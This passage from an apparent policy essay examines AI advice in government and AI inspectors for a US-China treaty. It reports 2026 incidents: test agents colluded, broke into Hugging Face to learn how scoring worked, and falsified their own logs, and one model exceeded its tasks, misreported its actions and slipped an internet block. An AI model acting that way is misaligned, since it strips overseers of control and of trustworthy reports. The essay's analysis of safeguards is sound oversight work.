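AI could make such a review harder. New systems may bypass the committees and chains of responsibility that an inquiry would examine. If a model predicted an attack, even its developers might be unable to explain the prediction. Officials tend to trust a computer's answer, so a ministry may allow less time for checking it. Models also learn from past data, so they are less likely to suggest a response that no government has tried. A state that can no longer work out why it made a mistake will find it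 harder to respond to criticism.

Misplaced trust can also build up as advice moves through a government. Suppose a false warning must pass through five offices to reach the head of government, and each office has an even chance of spotting the error. The warning gets through about 3% of the time. If staff trust the system so much that each office spots the error only one time in ten, it gets through 59% of the time.

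However, nobody has tested the argument by comparing governments that use such systems with governments that do not. Britain's failures over Iraq were also human ones. An AI adviser might have pointed out that the evidence of a threat was weak, and it would have left a record of what it told ministers. The scholars claim only that a state cannot adopt new norms unless it can learn, and that learning does not guarantee restraint.

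Trump and Xi's understanding that humans should always be involved in military decisions does not resolve the concern, because a human could still act on advice that nobody has properly checked. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless there are clear rules on which decisions people must make. AI could also encourage leaders to expect an easy win. Brookings' *Artificial intelligence, international security, and the risk of war* points out that aggressors have often believed new technology would bring a quick victory.

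The same problem could affect an AI treaty. If officials accepted a monitoring system's report of a violation without checking it, their government might abandon an agreement that its rival was keeping. Officials could reduce this risk by recording why they believed the report and what evidence would change their minds. A later inquiry could also examine these records.

### Would an AI inspector stay within its authority?

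In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models, although this was not part of their assigned tasks. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI systems, and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

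They found that about 1,200 agents had managed to communicate with one another, though OpenAI had intended to keep them isolated. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received impossible tasks by mistake and were looking for a way to pass the test anyway. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scoring worked, and their written reasoning shows they recognised that the attack was outside their task.

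Some agents also falsified the records of their own actions because they expected the scoring system to read them. The investigators found falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, although all the changes they saw were small. This is a problem for any treaty that relies on computing records, because a government could hand over its records without knowing that its own AI systems had altered them.

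The investigation also shows how hard it is to inspect AI at this scale. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had more than a thousand very long transcripts to analyse, so they delegated much of the work to what they called "often-unreliable AI agents". OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they said the report noted every removal that was important to their conclusions. They also admitted that they considered the risk that companies might stop inviting outside investigators when making some decisions about wording and redactions. Treaty inspectors who needed a government's permission to return would face similar pressure.

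In September, OpenAI shelved its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reported that the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back, and that in some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. It had also become less likely to give up before finishing a task. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said it was difficult to keep an agent within its limits while letting it overcome obstacles. An AI inspector would need the same balance, because it should keep looking when records seem incomplete but must not open files that the treaty protects.

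A different OpenAI model got around a block on internet access during training on 20 September. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reported that a monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes and that the run stopped about two and a half hours later. An AI inspector that went wrong for that long could leak many of the secrets it had read.

The inspected government might then suspect espionage, even if the cause was a malfunction. The new US-China incident channel could help, but only if it covered the inspectors too. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist, told VOA that an agent's unauthorised access to computer systems in either country would be a likely reason to use the channel. He said both governments would first need to require their AI companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on when to notify each other.

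These cases do not show that every AI inspector would misbehave. The July agents were taking a hacking test, whereas an inspector could have a narrow task and no hacking tools. OpenAI also discovered GPT-6.1 Astra's problems before releasing it, so testing can work. But safeguards can also fail, since OpenAI had intended to isolate the July agents. Governments could reasonably let an AI system search records and flag problems for people to check, but the evidence does not justify giving it unsupervised access to military secrets or the power to trigger a penalty.

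### Keeping the tools in check

If American and Chinese engineers built the inspector together, neither country would have to rely on a system designed entirely by the other. Publishing the code would let smaller states examine it too, though a violator could also use the code to practise deceiving the inspector. But joint systems are harder to control. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, warns that when several organisations run AI agents under shared rules, none of them can control the whole system alone. Some failures arise from interactions between agents, which no single organisation's safeguards cover. A treaty would therefore need to specify who could switch off a joint inspector and what would replace it.

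Each government could instead run its own tool on the same evidence. Suppose the tools make mistakes independently, and each catches 80% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of permitted activities.

| Rule for raising an alarm | Violations caught | Permitted activities wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One tool decides | 80% | 5% |
| Both tools must flag the activity | 64% | 0.25% |
| Either tool can flag the activity | 96% | 9.75% |

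Requiring both tools to agree almost eliminates false alarms, but a government that was cheating could keep its own tool from flagging anything. Letting either tool start an investigation and having people decide whether a violation occurred would be better. The tools' mistakes may also be related, since Haslett and colleagues found that Chinese and American models answer questions about values in similar ways. A second tool would also need access to the same secrets, which creates another way for those secrets to leak.

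Human review can catch mistakes that both tools make. Forethought's arbitration design includes human appeals and random audits of the system's rulings. If auditors checked 20 of 1,000 rulings and 5% of the 1,000 were wrong, they would have a 64% chance of finding at least one mistake. If 1% were wrong, the chance would be 18%. An online marketplace might have to accept those odds, but a treaty would probably produce few enough serious disputes for people to review every ruling. Reviewers would add little protection if they simply approved the system's conclusions, so they would need permission to see secret evidence and enough time to form their own view.

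Limits on what the tool can do are the most useful safeguard, because they reduce the damage whether the cause is bias, misuse or a malfunction. Fixed questions and a lack of internet access, which help protect secrets, are two such limits. Governments could also give an AI inspector only copies of agreed records and no power to impose penalties. The hardware and the people running it would have to enforce these limits, since GPT-6.1 Astra's behaviour shows that a model might not keep to its authorised task. A limited inspector would miss evidence outside the agreed records, but it could prompt human inspectors to request more.

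Governments would also have to find out why a tool had failed before using it again. METR has called for independent investigations of serious AI incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Investigators would determine which safeguards were active, whether the agents deceived people or colluded, and whether a particular part of their training caused the behaviour. They would also judge whether the developer's planned changes would fix the problem.

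METR expects that a full investigation could take weeks or months. A treaty could not go unmonitored for that long, because in Gan's model a country that cheated late in a pause could catch up within months. Governments would therefore need human inspectors who could take over while the AI system was out of use.
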